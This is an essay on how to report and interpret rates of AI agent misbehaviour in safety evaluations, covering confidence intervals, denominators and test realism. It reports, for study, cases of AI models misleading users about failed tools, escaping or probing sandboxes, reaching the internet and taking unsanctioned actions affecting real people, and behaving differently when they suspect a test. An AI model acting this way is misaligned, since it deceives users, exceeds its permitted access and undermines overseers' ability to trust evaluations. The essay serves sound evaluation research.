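Readers can judge a published rate only if they know how the researchers arrived at it. Most of these facts fit into a paragraph, and the researchers already have them when the study ends. A confidence interval is one of them, but it accounts only for sampling error, which may well be smaller than the other errors in a study of AI agents.

### What to report

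A report of a behavioural rate should give:

- *Model and setup:* the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the agent program and its tools, the sampling settings, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).
- *Scenarios:* how many there are, who wrote them, and how the researchers chose them, including any they dropped because nothing happened in them.
- *Runs per scenario:* the number, and whether it varied.
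- *Event count:* the definition of an event and the exact number of events, in the same unit as the denominator.
- *Interval:* the confidence level, the method, and the unit that the method treats as independent.
- *Target population:* whether the interval applies to these scenarios alone or to a wider set, and which set.
- *Grader validation:* who or what graded the runs, how many verdicts people checked, and what mistakes they found.
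- *Stopping rule:* whether the researchers fixed the number of runs in advance and, if they didn't, what made them stop.
- *Exclusions:* how many runs the researchers discarded or repeated, and why.

Excluding runs can change a rate noticeably. Suppose 10 of 210 runs crash and 24 of the other 200 show the behaviour. The rate is 12% if the crashes are unrelated to the behaviour, but 16% if every crashed run would have shown it.

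### One result in two versions

A company might announce: "Our agent deceives its users in only 12% of cases." A full report of the same study could read:

> The team tested version 3.1 of the agent from 2 to 6 November, with its released system prompt, tools and default settings. Three employees wrote 40 office tasks in which a tool fails without an error message, and the team used all 40. The agent attempted each task five times and misled the user about the failure in 24 of 200 runs (12%), spread across 10 tasks. The 95% interval is 4% to 20% for tasks that the same people might write in the same way, and 9% to 15% for these 40 tasks alone. The first interval uses standard errors clustered by task, and the second uses standard errors computed within tasks. A language model flagged 29 runs, and two people read them all and confirmed 24. They also read 100 of the 171 unflagged runs, chosen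 at random, and found no events. Missed events could raise the rate in these runs by up to 1.5 percentage points. The team fixed the number of runs in advance and repeated four that crashed before the agent replied. Every task contains a failing tool, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

The word "cases" in the announcement could mean several things. The agent misled the user in 12% of runs, but it did so at least once in 25% of tasks. If it misled the user in at least three of the five runs on four tasks, then it did so in most runs on 10% of tasks. All three percentages are correct, and a company could report whichever suits it.

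The wider interval assumes event counts of 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the ten tasks, which give a clustered standard error of 4.0 percentage points. A Wilson interval that treats the 200 runs as independent would be 8% to 17%. Reasonable methods also give slightly different intervals. For example, a Wilson interval based on the effective sample size of about 65 would be 6% to 22%.

The limit of 1.5 percentage points on missed events comes from the random check. If the grader had missed four or more events among the 171 unflagged runs, the chance that a random 100 of those runs contained none of them would be less than 3%. The limit is therefore three missed events, which is 1.5% of the 200 runs.

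Many published results leave out the interval or fail to explain it. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. It also quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", from which readers can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Resampling within problems measures only the randomness of repeated runs, so such bars can't support a claim about new problems. In the example above, this method would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 4.0.

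### A longer template, and an audit

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for safety tests that found no harmful replies. A developer would complete it once for each model and each kind of harm. Besides the counts and intervals, the developer would report the test's power to detect a difference chosen in advance, its results on reworded prompts, and how often the same procedure would draw harmful replies from a model known to be unsafe and from an acceptable one. The developer would also state the strongest claim that the test supports. If a harm has a suspected rate of one in 10,000 and none of the 520 AdvBench prompts produces it, that claim is an upper limit of one in 174 on the rate. Kaur wants developers to state this limit instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs.

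For correlated results, the template includes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the actual counts and a second interval from a model that allows for the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. It also includes the effective sample size, calculated using a design effect based on the number of replies per prompt. That formula is correct only if the sample size is the number of replies. For 328 prompts with five replies each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the effective sample size is 1,640/3, or about 547 replies. Dividing the 328 prompts by 3 would give about 109, which is too low because it corrects for correlation among replies that were never included in the sample size.

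Kaur argues that developers already have all the data the template requires. That seems right for the counts but optimistic for the two rates of harmful replies, because measuring them requires further experiments on reference models. A developer who thinks the template's 22 fields are too many could start with the exact counts, the unit and the correlation.

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in them included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none included the dependence between runs. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents are too old to show how developers report their results now.

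### When the units differ

One of the nine documents, Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2, shows how easily two units can get mixed up. On 4 of 328 prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts.

Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, for a total of 1,640. Users receive individual replies, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If a single harmful reply was enough for a prompt to count, the 4 prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful replies, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 replies would give the bottom of that range even if more than 4 replies were harmful. About half of the sampled replies to one of the four prompts were harmful, which suggests that harmful replies cluster by prompt.

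An incident rate depends on what is counted. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which Anthropic found three incidents where Claude models had reached the public internet during hacking exercises. The three incidents involved six runs, so the rate per 100,000 runs is 2.1 if incidents are counted and 4.3 if affected runs are counted.

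The choice of denominator matters far more here. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate about 2,600 times lower than three in 141,006, although the models behaved no better. Neither rate measures how often an agent attacks real systems when it has internet access by mistake, which would require dividing by the number of runs in which it had such access.

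*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The numerator and denominator both count runs, so a reader can calculate a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. This interval applies to a setup with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

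### How often Claude Opus 5.5 tries to leave its sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The Free Press Journal, in an article based on reporting by the news site Axios, attributes to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 the finding that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. The article adds Anthropic's caveat that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task otherwise, but it doesn't give the number of runs. A rate of 1.5% could mean:

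| Events and runs | 95% Wilson interval, if runs are independent |
|---|---|
| 3 of 200 | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| 15 of 1,000 | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| 150 of 10,000 | 1.3% to 1.8% |

According to the article, small failure rates can produce tens of thousands of incidents because labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Multiplying the 1.5% by all of a lab's tests would be a mistake, since most tests presumably don't give the model an impossible task and a way out.

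The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes several other safety results in words. Scores on election integrity, for example, were slightly lower than the previous model's but "within the margin of error". Readers can't tell from this how large the difference was or what the margin includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives a count for one coding task, in which the model succeeded 39 of 40 times at cutting a web app's load times. The Wilson interval is 87% to 99.6%, and it applies only to that task.

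A later test shows how much a rate depends on what counts as an event. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate flaws and left something useful outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and three other recent models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A Russian news report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), gives 0.6% to 1.6% as the share of cases in which the models tried to get out at all.

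The large number of scenarios also makes the results look more precise than they are. If each scenario counts as one run, 1.6% of 1,700 is about 27 events, with a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 2.3%. But the scenarios come from only 26 sandboxes, or about 65 per sandbox. Even a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same sandbox would reduce the effective sample size to about 400 and widen the interval to roughly 0.8% to 3.4%.

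### Scenarios unlike real use

O'Rahilly and Kaviani designed their scenarios to tempt the models, and Infobae notes Anthropic's warning that the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. The rate in a test can also be far below the rate in real use. Suppose an agent misleads its users only in very long conversations, and a test contains none. After a million runs without an event, the upper bound is three in a million, but the agent may be misleading every user who talks to it for long enough. Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to real ones, a test with no events puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment.

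A researcher who can estimate what share of real tasks the scenarios represent can calculate bounds on the overall rate. Suppose the scenarios represent 90% of real tasks and the rate in those is 12%. The overall rate is then at least 10.8%, if the behaviour never occurs in the remaining tasks, and at most 20.8%, if it always does. Sampling error in the 12% estimate widens this range.

Using a second published test may not help much. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with real user queries and found that the two sets differed from each other about as much as they differed from the queries. Agreement between them would therefore not show that either represents ordinary use.

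### Wording and changes in the served model

The wording of a prompt can change a rate by far more than the width of its interval. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the recent Claude models' rate of looking or reaching outside the sandbox fell from 21–32% to about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. A rate of 27% in 1,700 independent runs would have a 95% interval of only about 2 points either side. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the same rules had much less effect on an older model, Claude Mythos 5, which still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of cases.

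Writing several versions of each prompt and grouping them by scenario lets the interval account for some of this variation. The interval still doesn't cover a wording nobody thought of or a rule a customer adds later.

A rate can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT from week to week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next, though the largest changes tended to come with a new model. The researchers caution that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments affect this comparison, so the model itself may not have caused the variation. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one week may not describe the same product a month later.

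### Checking a forecast against real use

A developer can check whether a test rate carries over to real use by forecasting the rate before release and measuring it afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this with a deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in past conversations drawn at random from recent use of an older model. The team searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then finalised the grader's instructions for each kind. After release, it applied the same grader to real replies and compared the rates with its forecasts.

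The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after that model's release. It analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. A standard test, made up of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The comparison includes only misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the standard test covers nothing else. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that the team tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time.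 The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% without either condition, though the article later mentions that the figure applies to large changes.

There were only nine kinds of disallowed content, so these percentages probably come from few comparisons. If the simulation was right in 24 of 26 comparisons, the Wilson interval would be 76% to 98%.

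The forecast rates also matched the observed ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of rates. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others whatever the model, so even a crude forecast can achieve a high correlation. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but on average it was no more accurate by the measure the team had chosen in advance. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The simulation therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

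The largest forecast error, on the calculator disguised as a web search, shows that a sampling interval can leave out much of the uncertainty in a forecast. Even if the forecast had been based on only 2 events in 100,000 replies, the upper limit of its Wilson interval would have been 7.3 per 100,000, far below the real rate of 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors to the simulated environment by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because these conversations were real, any remaining difference from the real rate came mainly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

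A realistic environment is harder to build for agents, because their tools act on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. The OpenAI team used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. It then showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. This judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only copies of online services.

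Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's user conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the same method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises it is in a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Being able to tell the difference when asked doesn't prove that the model thinks about it while working. But in 62% to 76% of runs in tests of misconduct, the model's written reasoning included discussion of how it was being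 overseen or judged, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure.

In the sandbox tests, the recent Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, according to Clubic. The recent models also misused what they found far less often. A sceptic could therefore attribute part of the improvement to better recognition of tests, and Anthropic cannot tell whether suspecting a test makes the models more cautious or whether training makes them both more suspicious and more cautious.

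There is some evidence that agents behave worse when they suspect a test, so test rates of misbehaviour may be too high, rather than too low as one might assume. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models which often reason about being tested respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising and suggests that a model's idea of what the test is for may help explain it. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* reports that O'Rahilly likewise says Claude may keep to its limits better when it takes a situation to be real.

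Both companies are describing their own models, and OpenAI's finding covers only warnings, so other kinds of misconduct may show the usual pattern. For now, nobody knows whether to adjust a test rate up or down to correct for models recognising the test. Comparisons between models may be more reliable, because OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production.

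Researchers can at least report how often the agent mentions that it might be in a test, and the rate of the behaviour with and without such a mention. Suppose the agent in the 200-run example mentions a test in 80 runs and shows the behaviour in 4 of them (5%), compared with 20 of the other 120 (17%). Suspicion might make the agent more careful, or the tasks that look most artificial might also be the least tempting. Comparing runs of the same task rules out the second explanation, but an agent can recognise a test without writing that down.
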